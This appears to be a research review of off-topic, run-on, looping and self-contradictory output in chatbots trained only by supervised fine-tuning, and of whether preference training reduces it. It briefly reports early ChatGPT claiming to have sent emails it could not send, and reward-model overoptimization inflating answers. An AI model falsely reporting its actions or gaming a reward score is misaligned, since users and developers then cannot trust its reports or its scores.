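# Off-Topic and Inconsistent Output in Supervised Fine-Tuned Chatbots, and Whether Preference Training Reduces It

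## How a chatbot is trained, and what counts as off-topic or inconsistent

A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a language model, a program that predicts text, which its developers have trained further to answer requests. This further training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and continues with preference training, in which it learns from judgements that one answer is better than another. Models that have had only SFT sometimes stray from the question, contradict themselves, or answer well once and badly the next time. Preference training should make these failures rarer, since someone choosing between two answers will seldom pick the one that ignores the question. Whether it does has to be tested, and the result depends a good deal on what counts as a failure and which two models are compared.

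### One prompt through the stages of training

In January 2022, OpenAI's researchers introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with the example prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6-year-old," which lecturers have since reused. The request is easy for an adult to understand, but a model responds to it differently after each stage of training.

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the tokens so far. Software then picks one, appends it and repeats the process. During pretraining, developers run the model over trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code, and adjust it to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The result is a base model, which Lambert calls "a glorified autocomplete model" in *Lecture 1* of a course on chatbot training.

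Nothing in pretraining marks a request as something to answer. A base model continues the moon prompt as if it came from a document likely to contain such a line, so the output can be a reasonable continuation but useless as an answer. One likely document is a list of similar exercises, so the base model GPT-3 might continue with "Please explain climate change to a six-year old", an example that the OpenAI researcher Jan Leike gave to Kahn in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”* (2022). In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Leike said GPT-3 might also ramble through gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, and explained that it treats a prompt like "text on a random webpage". An explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that GPT-3 may follow "What is the capital of France?" with "(2 points)", as though the question came from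 an exam.

SFT trains the model on the same task, predicting the next token, but with different text. Developers collect demonstrations, which are example answers written by a person or another model. In *Lecture 7* of a Stanford course, Yang shows a human demonstration for the moon prompt that begins "A giant rocket ship blasted off from Earth carrying astronauts to the moon" and ends with the astronauts bringing rocks home. Training raises the probability of "blasted" after "A giant rocket ship", then of "off", and so on to the last token. After many demonstrations on many subjects, the model learns to follow a request with an answer. SFT trains it to respond to the moon prompt by writing, token by token, what a demonstrator would probably have written.

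Preference training starts from two answers to the same prompt. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) gives a pair for the moon prompt, one opening "The Apollo program culminated in a successful lunar landing in 1969" and the other "People built a special rocket to go to the moon". Both are true and about the landing, but a judge who keeps the child in mind will pick the one about the special rocket. Developers ask for comparisons because, as Yang explains, people's numerical ratings are noisy and badly calibrated, and it is easier to say which of two answers is better than to give one a 6.6. For the moon prompt, preference training teaches the model to favour whole answers of the kind that judges pick, whether or not anyone wrote them as examples.

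The older way to do this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People cannot read every answer that a model writes during training, so developers first train a reward model, which scores answers to prompts. They adjust it until the preferred answers in their comparisons tend to score higher than the rejected ones. Then the chatbot writes its own answers to the moon prompt, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call training data on-policy when the model being trained wrote it. The first RLHF chatbots used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm whose main idea is to limit how much the model can change in any one update. Simpler algorithms are less stable because the scores of a few sampled answers give a noisy estimate of how the model should change.

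A reward model only estimates what people like. If training optimizes this estimate too hard, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, for instance by getting longer and longer. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model, usually the SFT model, as a reference model, and subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the chatbot's probabilities move away from those of the reference. This is called the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It limits how far the model can move from the reference over the whole of training, in addition to PPO's limit on each step.

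Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chatbot directly on stored pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. It makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the reference model. DPO needs less compute than PPO and is much simpler to run, but standard DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, which may not be on-policy. Many recent recipes then add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks a maths answer or runs the model's code. RLVR is not preference training because it uses no comparisons, but it often follows preference training directly, which makes the effects of the two harder to measure separately.

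### Off-topic output

Off-topic output is text that does not address the request. A chatbot given the moon prompt might explain how bees make honey. It might explain the landing properly, then invent the user's next message ("Now explain black holes") and answer that too. Or it might explain the landing in Portuguese to someone who wrote in English.

Those cases are easy to classify. *RankJudge* (2026), a tool that generates test conversations with deliberate flaws, includes a harder one called "tangential drift", where a reply reads plausibly but dwells on related material and misses the point. An example would be three paragraphs on how engineers built the Saturn V rocket that never get to the landing. Such a reply is off-topic because it leaves out what the user requested, but graders will disagree about it more than about the Portuguese example. A dull, overlong or too technical explanation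 of the landing is still on topic. So is the "Apollo program" answer in Lambert's pair, though it is a poor answer for a six-year-old.

### Inconsistency

The review *Consistency in Language Models* (2025) defines consistency broadly, as "using language similarly in similar settings or avoiding contradictions". For comparing chatbots, the relevant kind of inconsistency is unjustified disagreement between a model's own answers. Answers can disagree when the same prompt is repeated, when it is reworded, or between turns of a conversation, and a model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

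Chatbots normally pick tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different text each time. If someone asks ten times how many astronauts walked on the moon during Apollo 11 and gets "two" seven times and "three" the other three, the chatbot is inconsistent across repeated samples. Different wordings of the same correct explanation don't count as inconsistency, but uneven quality does, such as when the same prompt produces a child's story on one try and a page of orbital mechanics on the next. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) gives an idea of how much quality can vary between attempts. A 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model got 56% of a set of school maths problems right on a single attempt. With sixteen attempts per problem, at least one was right for 94% or more of the problems.

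The word "unjustified" allows for questions that have no single answer. Karouzos and colleagues found that one finished chatbot's sampled answers to a set of prompts about contested values still contradicted one another, and they could not determine whether this reflected a real range of views or incoherence.

A chatbot is inconsistent across rewordings if, for example, it answers "Buzz Aldrin" to "Who was the second person on the moon?" but "Michael Collins" to "Which astronaut followed Armstrong onto the surface?" *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tests for this using deterministic decoding, under which the same prompt always yields the same text, so any disagreement comes from the wording rather than from random sampling. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), models on average gave a single answer across all paraphrases for roughly 70–85%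 of questions, and two to four different answers for the rest.

A chatbot can also contradict something it said earlier in the same conversation. It might tell the child that the astronauts' footprints are still there because the moon has no wind, then say four messages later that the wind has blown them away. Users can also provoke contradictions. In an example from *MultiChallenge* (2025), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, the model's setup guide for an e-reader includes registering the device after connecting it to wifi. The user later suggests that, with the wifi connected, only choosing a book remains. Most leading models of the time agreed, contradicting the guide. Under the rules in *RankJudge*, a change of position counts against a chatbot only if it fails to acknowledge what changed and why.

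### Factual errors and harmful content

A chatbot can be on topic and consistent but still wrong, as when it dates the Moon landing to 1968 every time, however the question is worded. If a question has one right answer and two samples give different answers, at least one of them must be false. Agreement between samples doesn't show that they are correct.

*Same Question, Different Answers* separates inconsistency from other errors by comparing two accuracy figures: the average over all wordings of a question, and the accuracy of the model's most frequent answer. If a model is asked every question in three wordings and always gets exactly two right, its average accuracy is 67% and its majority-vote accuracy is 100%. The gap between them is due entirely to inconsistency.

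Hallucination, meaning made-up information, is only sometimes off-topic, and the same is true of harmful content. An otherwise good explanation that includes an invented quotation from Neil Armstrong contains a hallucination but stays on topic. If an accurate explanation ends with an insult, the reply is harmful but still addresses the request. Kahn reported that GPT-3 tended to veer into descriptions of violence, which could be both harmful and off-topic.

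To handle such overlaps, the grading scheme in *Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning* (2026) lets a judge attach several labels to one conversation, such as topic drift, contradiction and unsupported content, and then name the most harmful problem. Separate labels matter because much of the evidence on preference training consists of win rates, the share of head-to-head comparisons in which judges prefer one model's answer to another's. A win rate can rise because answers became friendlier or better laid out, even if they miss the question just as often.

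### What a fair test compares

Measuring the effect of preference training requires comparing the SFT model with the preference-trained model made from it, using the same prompts, sampling settings and graders. A comparison with the base model would also include the effects of SFT. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) led with the finding that people preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's. That result alone doesn't show that preference training contributed anything, since InstructGPT had also learned from demonstrations and GPT-3 had not.

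The developers of the Olmo models publish a copy after each training stage, which lets researchers see how misleading the base model can be as a starting point. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports how often OLMo-2-7B failed to recall information from its prompt. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much sixteen answers to the same prompt differed in meaning for two Olmo 3 chatbots: Think, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and Instruct, which answers directly.

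| | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B, recall failures per 400 | 194 | 58 | 49 | 48 |
| Olmo 3 Think, diversity of answers (% of base) | 100 | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, diversity of answers (% of base) | 100 | 62 | 39 | 34 |

The full recipe cut recall failures by three quarters, but SFT accounts for 136 of the 146 failures that disappeared, and DPO for only 9. A reader who saw only the first and last columns might well credit preference training with the drop. The Think row shows why the "after" model should be the one that comes immediately after preference training. DPO lowered diversity by four points and RLVR raised it by four, so comparing the SFT model with the finished chatbot would show no change.

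A chatbot's answers can differ because some are wrong or because several are good, so lower diversity does not necessarily mean better consistency. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers on a test of following precise formatting instructions, about 83% of the loss in diversity remained, which means most of the diversity lost on that test was legitimate variety.

Comparing a model before and after preference training measures the combined effect of the new method and the new data. DPO reduced diversity by 4 points in Think and 23 in Instruct, but the two models had different SFT and preference data, and Think had little diversity left to lose by then. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* similarly warns that comparing published checkpoints does not isolate the effect of any one training objective. Isolating the effect of comparing preferred and rejected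 answers requires another model that starts from the same SFT model and gets more SFT on only the preferred answers from the same pairs.

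## Failures observed in chatbots trained only on demonstrations

Most public chatbots have had preference training, so the evidence on SFT-only models comes mainly from research systems and open models. Before 2022, researchers usually built chatbots by training them on human conversations. More recently, developers have trained many open models with SFT on text from a stronger model. The older chatbots were much weaker and made small talk instead of carrying out instructions, so their failure rates are a poor guide to how often current models fail. Studies of them are still useful because researchers counted particular failures reply by reply.

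### Ignoring the user and changing the subject

Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, asked undergraduates to chat about anything they liked with four chatbots, and collected 400 conversations averaging about 30 messages. Annotators checked every chatbot reply for 16 behaviours and marked about 10% as ignoring what the user had just said. Since the chatbot wrote about half the messages, it would ignore a typical student once or twice per conversation at that rate. Depending on the chatbot, around 10–20% of replies interrupted the conversation with something unrelated. Less than 1% were hard to understand, so the off-topic replies were mostly clearly written.

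All four chatbots predate ChatGPT, but they were not simple SFT models. One, for example, used a separate model to screen out replies that contradicted earlier ones. Small talk also allows a wider range of replies than an instruction does. OpenAI's ratings of InstructGPT record whether an answer attempts the right task, so they come closer to measuring how often a model ignores instructions.

An SFT model can also drift towards the wrong subject by mixing up its demonstrations. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 demonstrations, and traces errors in its answers back to the training data. The model sometimes answered a question with words or facts from a demonstration about a similar concept. It was also inconsistent across rewordings. It got one question about the creation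 of something wrong, but answered correctly when annotators reworded the question to include the word "credited".

*Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (Pant, 2025) gives a rough overall failure rate for a more recent SFT-only model. Pant trained OPT-350M, a very small model from Meta, on the preferred answers from a set of comparisons, then gave it 50 ordinary requests. A reward model rated 56% of the replies as helpful, up from 22% for the base model. Some of the other 44% may have been incomplete or bland rather than off-topic, because Pant cut every reply off at 50 tokens and set the threshold for "helpful" after looking at sample outputs.

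### Running past the end of the answer

A language model receives a conversation as one text, with markers showing who wrote each message. The model has to produce a special end-of-text token to finish its answer, which makes the software stop generating text. If it doesn't, it continues with whatever is likely to come next, which in a conversation is often another message from the user.

Users reported that Vicuna, a 2023 chatbot, kept writing after its answer and made up the user's next messages. Its developers had made it by supervised fine-tuning of Meta's Llama on conversations people had shared from ChatGPT. In *Is not stopping after End Of answer, hallucinates the whole conversation*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the user "underlines" complained that it "hallucinates further Human instructions and Assistant replies". Another user, "jweb", posted a full example from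 StableVicuna, a later version, in *Single input dialog does not stop, probably until max_new_tokens*. The user had typed only "Hello! How are you ?". The chatbot replied politely, wrote a thank-you from the user, invented a question from the user about making money from home, and answered it with a list of nine websites. It then wrote another thank-you from the user and kept going.

Other users blamed the way the original Vicuna handled special tokens, which its developers changed in the next version. StableVicuna's developers had applied RLHF to the faulty model, and the result still failed to stop generating text when it should, so preference training does not automatically fix this kind of fault.

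A similar problem affected TRL, a widely used library for training language models. One of its developers, vwxyzjn, reported in *Learning to generate EOS tokens* that "sometimes the trained SFT models do not learn to stop generations". The library could prepare demonstrations without an end-of-text token at the end, so the model had no examples of stopping to learn from. The proposed fix was to add the token to the training data.

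Base models can also keep writing after they have answered. The base model in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) often gave a correct answer and then added irrelevant text. Its training data had end-of-text tokens in the right places, but it was never trained to predict them. In *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), Llama 2 answered a bar exam question and then generated new questions, with answer choices, until it reached its length limit. SFT reduced this. The problem therefore seems to depend largely on whether developers prepare the demonstrations properly, and much less on whether the model has had preference training.

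Such failures can be rare. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Power Chatbots for Collecting User Self-Reported Data* (2023) examined 3,916 messages from chatbots based on GPT-3. About 1% were self-talk, meaning text that was not addressed to the user, and in six cases the chatbot wrote the user's next reply. Participants usually responded to the self-talk to keep the conversation going. These figures are only a rough guide to SFT models, because the researchers relied on prompts to make GPT-3 act as a chatbot.

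A model can also start the user's next message too early. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) describes a model that learned to solve problems from repeated copies of the same solutions and got 95.4% right. After further fine-tuning on answers without the reasoning, its accuracy fell to 22.5%. When the researchers then forced it to answer, nearly all of its answers ended by opening a new user message. When they blocked it from ending its turn, it wrote until the length limit in 97% of samples, and the median sample contained 180 supposedly final answers. A model that had seen each solution only once still scored 94.8% after the same further fine-tuning. Both models learned from demonstrations, so the difference came from how often the demonstrations were repeated.

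### Short and repetitive text

A reply can be too short because the model has imitated its demonstrations well. *An Evaluation of Generative Pre-Training Model-based Therapy Chatbot for Caregivers* (2021) compared a language model before and after fine-tuning on therapists' replies to people caring for relatives. The fine-tuned model's replies averaged about 18 words, close to the therapists' average, and one was just "Wow!". After fine-tuning, the model also produced more outputs with no English words, such as a row of question marks.

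The language model behind the chatbot in *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2022) tended to say goodbye after seven turns, with phrases like "I have to go" or "It was nice talking", whether or not the user wanted to leave. Its developers banned a list of farewell phrases and had the chatbot switch to a different reply generator before the seventh turn.

Repetition is the opposite problem. The GPT-3 chatbots mentioned above repeated themselves in 3.8% of messages, for instance by repeatedly opening with "That's great" and then asking a question that began "can you". In *From Loops to Oops* (2024), instruction-tuned models repeated themselves less than their base versions when listing facts, but they invented more facts on average, stopped sooner, and sometimes ignored the expected format. The paper uses InstructGPT as its reference for instruction tuning, so its results may reflect preference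 training as well as SFT.

Severe repetition has returned in reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, gave open models problems from AIME, an American high-school maths contest. They counted a response as looping if the same run of 30 words or tokens appeared in it at least 20 times. The rates below are for temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable next token.

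| Model | Training on reasoning text | Looping responses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | SFT | 76 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SFT | 49 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | SFT | 37 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | SFT | 54 |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | SFT | 30 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | SFT | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | SFT | 43 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | SFT, then reinforcement learning | 45 |

The OpenThinker3 models looped even though they learned from text written by a larger model, QwQ-32B, which looped in only 4% of its responses. In one example, OpenThinker3-1.5B was given a probability problem about arranging twelve letters into two-letter words. It correctly counted the ways of pairing the letters, then got stuck on how to spell a pair, repeatedly writing variations of "so the word is the two letters in order". When QwQ-32B took over just before the final loop, it made progress on the problem.

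Phi-4 rarely looped before its developers trained it on reasoning text, even though Pipis and colleagues used a looser definition of looping for ordinary chatbots. After supervised fine-tuning on that text, it looped in 43% of responses. It often found and presented the answer, then repeated phrases like "We'll produce answer in plain text" indefinitely. A small amount of reinforcement learning made almost no difference, but this may have been reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards rather than preference training.

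All these rates overstate what a typical user would see, because looping largely disappears at the higher temperatures most providers recommend for reasoning models. The models still wrote longer answers than QwQ-32B did at those temperatures, so the added randomness hid part of the problem without removing it.

### Contradicting an earlier statement

An early neural chatbot told a user that it was a lawyer and, when asked about its work again, that it was a doctor. Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2018) used this example in *Dialogue Natural Language Inference* to illustrate the inconsistency they wanted to measure. Someone could be both a lawyer and a doctor, so they counted two statements as contradictory if the same person would be unlikely to make both, even if the statements didn't logically conflict.

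Their data came from Persona-Chat, a collection of conversations in which people played characters using a short list of facts. Annotators reduced each fact to a simple form, such as "I, have pet, dog". The researchers then used rules to find contradictory pairs, matching statements of liking something with statements of disliking it, "short" with "tall", and three sisters with four. For a more reliable test set, three people labelled each pair, and the researchers kept only the pairs where at least two agreed with the original label.

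Welleck and colleagues measured contradictions in live conversation by giving a chatbot trained on Persona-Chat a character to play. After each of 100 conversations, the person who had talked to it marked every statement that contradicted its character or something it had said earlier. The participants marked 23% of its statements, or 25% after a statistical adjustment for how strict each person was. The chatbot chose its replies by ranking a list of possible ones, and a reply could rank highly despite contradicting a known fact. In one test its character loved country music, but its two top-ranked replies were "yes . i do not like country though" and "i hate country music . you ?". Re-ranking the replies with a contradiction detector cut the adjusted rate from 25% to 16%.

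Newer chatbots had the same weakness. *Will I Sound Like Me?* (2020) tested three on the same kind of data, where ten of the 31 possible replies in each set contradicted the character. The chatbots were "highly insensitive to contradictions", even when given the character's facts.

Characters cover only personal facts, so Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020), in *I like fish, especially dolphins*, built a broader benchmark called DECODE. They showed workers part of a conversation and asked them to continue it so that the last message contradicted something the same speaker had said before. The workers also marked the earlier messages that it contradicted. They produced 17,713 contradictory conversations. For testing, the researchers used the 4,121 that three other annotators had all judged contradictory, plus an equal number of conversations without contradictions.

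The researchers also collected 764 conversations between people and chatbots. In one, a chatbot described itself as "a stay at home mom" and then, when the user asked how many children it had, replied that it didn't have any yet. Contradictions made up 381 of the 8,933 messages, or about 4%. This rate doesn't reflect ordinary use, because half of the conversations end in a contradiction by design and the researchers had told some workers to goad the chatbots into one. The best automatic detector would have reported about three times the actual number of contradictions. It caught 74% of them, but only 24% of the messages it flagged were contradictions.

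Nie and colleagues also had BlenderBot, a 2.7-billion-parameter supervised chatbot, write new replies at points taken from these conversations. Human judges found contradictions in 29–38% of the replies, depending on how the software chose words. At half of these points, a chatbot had already contradicted itself, so the figure measures how BlenderBot performs in difficult cases, not how often it would contradict itself in normal use.

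The conversations that Finch and colleagues collected are a better guide to normal use, because the students were cooperative and chose their own subjects. Self-contradictions, contradictions of the user's statements and needless repetition appeared in about 5% of replies. *MoCoRP* (2025) describes how researchers have continued to use both earlier datasets to build more consistent chatbots. The published contradiction rates depend so heavily on how researchers choose the conversations that they can't be combined into a single estimate.

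### The first instruction-tuned GPT-4

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led the creation of ChatGPT, described these failures in an early version of GPT-4. In Patel's interview *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, he recalled that the model finished its initial training in August 2022 and that OpenAI then fine-tuned it to follow instructions. He said the results excited everyone and the model would "occasionally give you amazing outputs", but it was also unreliable, made things up, and sometimes produced "pretty unhinged outputs". Schulman concluded that it was not ready for release.

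This is good evidence that a very strong model can still be erratic after its first round of fine-tuning, but weak evidence about SFT, because Schulman never described the model as SFT-only. OpenAI made it with the "whole stack" of its instruction-following project, which Schulman called the company's flagship reinforcement learning effort, so the model may well have had RLHF already. Schulman also gave no failure rate and described no specific unhinged answer.

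Schulman attributes the later improvement to clearer training data as well as the training method. OpenAI had been developing chat models separately from its instruction-following models, and it eventually combined the data from both projects. The instruction-following task, which Schulman summarised as completing a text "in a nice or helpful way", was vague enough to confuse both the model and the people writing its training data. People already had an intuitive idea of how a helpful chat assistant should behave, so the chat data was clearer, and the resulting models had "a much more coherent personality".

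Schulman gave another example of a failure that better data could fix. Early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email when they had no way to send one. About 30 examples explaining what the model couldn't do were enough to correct this, and the correction carried over to other abilities the examples didn't mention.

### Bing Chat

In February 2023, Microsoft released Bing Chat, which was based on GPT-4. Some of its long conversations became notorious, including one in which it declared its love for a *New York Times* columnist. Outside observers thought it behaved like a model trained without RLHF, a form of preference training, and some pointed to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Microsoft had released it without safety training.

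A later *New Yorker* article gave a different account, in which Microsoft tested an early copy of GPT-4 and then fine-tuned it on comparisons from hundreds of workers. The article mentioned RLHF by name.

The two accounts may describe different periods. Microsoft later replaced the original chatbot with one that behaved much more like an RLHF-trained model, and the article may have dated work on the replacement too early. Alternatively, Microsoft may have used RLHF before the release but done it badly. Without a record of how the company trained the February version, it is unclear whether Bing Chat is an example of a chatbot without preference training or of preference training failing.

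## Why imitating demonstrations leaves these failures in place

Some of the failures above come from badly prepared data, such as demonstrations with no end-of-text token, and developers can fix those by correcting the data. Researchers have also proposed reasons why SFT would leave a chatbot unreliable even without such mistakes, five of which come up repeatedly. The evidence for these five varies a lot, and some point to remedies other than preference training.

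### The SFT loss

All five explanations start from the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. For a prompt x and a demonstration made up of the tokens y₁, y₂, …, yₙ, the SFT loss is

loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

Here p(y₂ | x, y₁) is the probability the model gives the demonstration's second token, given the prompt and the first token. Suppose the demonstration for the moon prompt begins "A giant rocket ship" and each word is one token. If the model gives those tokens probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, they add 1.61, 2.30, 0.69 and 0.11 to the loss, or 4.71 in total. Multiplying the four probabilities gives 0.009, and −log 0.009 is also 4.71. The loss therefore measures how improbable the whole demonstration is under the model.

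Developers often compute the fine-tuning loss only on the answer's tokens. Meta did this for its chatbot Llama 2-Chat, setting the loss on the user's prompt to zero and going through the demonstrations twice (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *LLAMA 2*). No term in the loss measures whether an answer addresses the question or agrees with the model's other answers. The model learns to do either only to the extent that it helps predict the demonstrations.

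### Copying the bad demonstrations

People who write demonstrations differ in skill and care. Touvron and colleagues say that a model trained on these demonstrations learns the full range of quality, including "the tail-end of poorly executed annotation".

If 3% of the demonstrations are off-topic, a model that learns perfectly will go off-topic in 3% of its replies, because the average loss is lowest when the model gives each answer the same probability that the demonstrators did. The chance of at least one off-topic reply in a 20-turn conversation is then 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. Cutting the share of off-topic demonstrations to 1% still leaves an 18% chance. These figures hold only if replies are independent. If the off-topic demonstrations cluster around a few kinds of prompt, the model's off-topic replies will too, so fewer conversations will contain one but some will contain several.

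The tendency to copy everything comes from the direction in which SFT measures the difference between the model and its data. KL divergence, the measure behind the KL penalty, depends on which of the two distributions comes first. If d(y) is the share of demonstrators who would give answer y, and m(y) is the model's probability of giving it, then

forward KL = Σ d(y) log [d(y) / m(y)]

reverse KL = Σ m(y) log [m(y) / d(y)]

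Forward KL is an average over what the demonstrators write, while reverse KL is an average over the model's own output. The average SFT loss equals the forward KL plus a constant that depends only on how varied the demonstrations are, so reducing one reduces the other. The table below compares three models, assuming that 97% of demonstrations are on topic, 3% are off topic and none are nonsense.

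| Model's answers (on topic / off-topic / nonsense) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 97% / 3% / 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 100% / 0% / 0% | infinite | 0.03 |
| 87.3% / 2.7% / 10% | 0.11 | infinite |

A user would want the second model, which never goes off-topic, but it has the worst forward KL because it can't produce something that demonstrators sometimes write. The third model writes nonsense a tenth of the time, yet its forward KL is only 0.11. A model that is too small, or has trained too briefly, to fit all its demonstrations can therefore assign a good deal of probability to text that nobody would write.

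Reverse KL ranks these two models correctly, but developers can't calculate it from demonstrations alone, because they would need to know how likely a demonstrator was to write each answer the model generates. Even if they knew this, the first model would score best, because an exact copy has a divergence of zero in either direction. Removing the off-topic 3% requires some information about which answers are bad.

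That information can come from cleaning the data. Touvron and colleagues found that their results "notably improved" when they set aside millions of demonstrations from outside sources and used fewer but better ones, eventually 27,540. They also found that demonstrations from different suppliers produced markedly different models. Both findings suggest that models copy the quality of their data, and that developers can improve that data before using comparisons.

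Touvron and colleagues offer the "tail-end" claim to explain why the worst answers gradually disappeared over successive rounds of RLHF, but they did not test it by varying the share of bad demonstrations. They also argue that people differ less when comparing two answers than when writing their own. When they checked 180 examples by hand, the SFT model's answers were often as good as the human demonstrations. This fits the idea that the model had matched its data, but gives little information about how bad its rarest answers were.

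Sampling settings can also suppress rare answers. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares each token's probability and rescales the results to sum to one. If a single token decides whether a reply goes off-topic, this cuts a 3% chance of an off-topic reply to about 0.1%, and the chance of at least one in 20 turns to about 2%. Low temperatures also have drawbacks, such as the looping seen in reasoning models.

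### Errors that build up

During SFT, the model predicts each token from the demonstrator's earlier tokens, even where it would have written something else. Ren (2025) notes in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* that this practice, called teacher forcing, differs from normal use, in which the model has to continue from its own text. Suppose a chatbot answering the moon prompt drifts into the chemistry of rocket fuel. It must then continue a passage that no demonstrator would have written for a six-year-old, and the demonstrations haven't shown it how to get back to the astronauts.

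Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, studied this problem in programs that learned to play a racing game and *Mario Bros.* by imitating an expert. Standard training assumes that the program will face situations in use similar to those in its training data. But a program that steers slightly wrong ends up on parts of the track where the expert never drove, and is then more likely to make another mistake. They derived a limit on how far the program can fall short of the expert, which grows with the square of the task's length.

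*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) uses a simple case to explain why the damage can grow with the square of the answer's length. Suppose a model that has made no mistakes so far has a probability ε of making one at each step, and the first mistake spoils that step and every later one. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). With ε at 0.001, the model spoils an average of 4.9 tokens in a 100-token answer and 18.8 in a 200-token answer, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the damage. If each mistake spoiled only one token, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

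A writer can often recover from a bad sentence. Theorists call a task recoverable if an expert who took over after a mistake would lose little by it. The looping answer about two-letter words was recoverable, since the larger model made progress when it took over. The smaller model had learned from the larger model's text but couldn't escape the loop on its own. The compounding argument predicts this pattern, although one example can't rule out that the smaller model was simply worse at the problem.

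Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that imitation from a fixed set of demonstrations need not suffer from compounding errors. They analyse the logarithmic loss, which SFT uses, whereas earlier analyses counted how often the learner chose a different action from the expert. Because this loss adds up over the whole answer, keeping it low limits how far the model's complete answers can differ from the expert's, including any drift late in the text. A model that matched the demonstrators' next-token probabilities exactly would also produce each complete answer with the same probability as they would, however long the answer was.

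For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, they showed that the learner's shortfall is at most roughly

(R × log |Π|) / n

where R is the highest total reward available, |Π| is the number of strategies that the learner could end up with, and n is the number of demonstrations. The length of the task does not appear. If every step earns its own reward, R grows with length, but the shortfall then grows in proportion to length and not to its square. They also proved that, without further assumptions, letting the learner consult the expert during training can't improve on this.

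These results assume that one of the learner's possible strategies reproduces the expert exactly and the learner uses the same parameters at every step. A language model meets the second condition, but probably can't reproduce a large group of human annotators exactly. The annotators also sometimes answer the same prompt differently. For experts who vary like this, Foster and colleagues found that growth with the square of the length can be unavoidable unless the task meets a further condition similar to recoverability.

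Foster and colleagues' experiments gave mixed results. In a simulated walking task and the Atari game *Beamrider*, the learner did no worse relative to the expert as the task grew from 50 steps to 500. They also trained a small language model to close a string of brackets in the right order by learning from another model of the same design. With the number of demonstrations held fixed, the learner made more mistakes on longer strings. The researchers attribute this to the task getting harder. They estimated the complexity of the expert's network from the size of its weights, and found that this estimate grew with the length of the string.

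If they are right, the language model's errors were not compounding in Ross and Bagnell's sense, but a user would still find that longer answers went wrong more often. Foster and colleagues expect that imitation from fixed data is sometimes unstable in practice, and say that current theory is too coarse to explain when.

Ross and Bagnell's remedy was to train the learner over several rounds of play, gradually handing control from the expert to the learner. The learner practises in the situations its own behaviour leads to, without comparing answers. If compounding errors cause a chatbot's failures, on-policy training should help with or without comparisons. In that case, DPO on stored answers from other models would do little, since the chatbot still wouldn't be practising on its own text.

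### No separate penalty for bad answers

Suppose the demonstration continues "A giant rocket ship blasted off", and the model gives "blasted" a probability of 0.6. The loss for that token is 0.51, no matter which tokens get the other 0.4. That 0.4 could all be on "took" and "lifted", which would lead to equally good answers, or on "museum", which might lead to a review of a tourist attraction.

In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) trained OPT-350M on the preferred answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which pairs answers people preferred with answers they rejected. They also tracked the probability of the rejected answers, which were not used in training. Both kinds of answer became more probable as training went on, and the rejected answer in a pair sometimes ended up more probable than the preferred one.

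They then added a penalty to the SFT loss, creating a method they called odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO). If an answer has probability P, its odds are P / (1 − P). ORPO adds the term

−log σ(log [odds of preferred answer / odds of rejected answer])

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The term shrinks as the preferred answer's odds grow relative to those of the rejected one, and developers choose how much weight to give it. With the same model and data, the preferred answers became about as probable as before, while the rejected answers became less probable.

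The contrast shows that SFT on good answers doesn't reliably teach a model to avoid worse ones. It is weaker evidence about off-topic output, because the rejected answers in HH-RLHF mostly attempt the same request as the preferred ones. The two share much of their vocabulary and format, so learning to write like an assistant should make both more probable. Hong and colleagues did not track answers on unrelated subjects.

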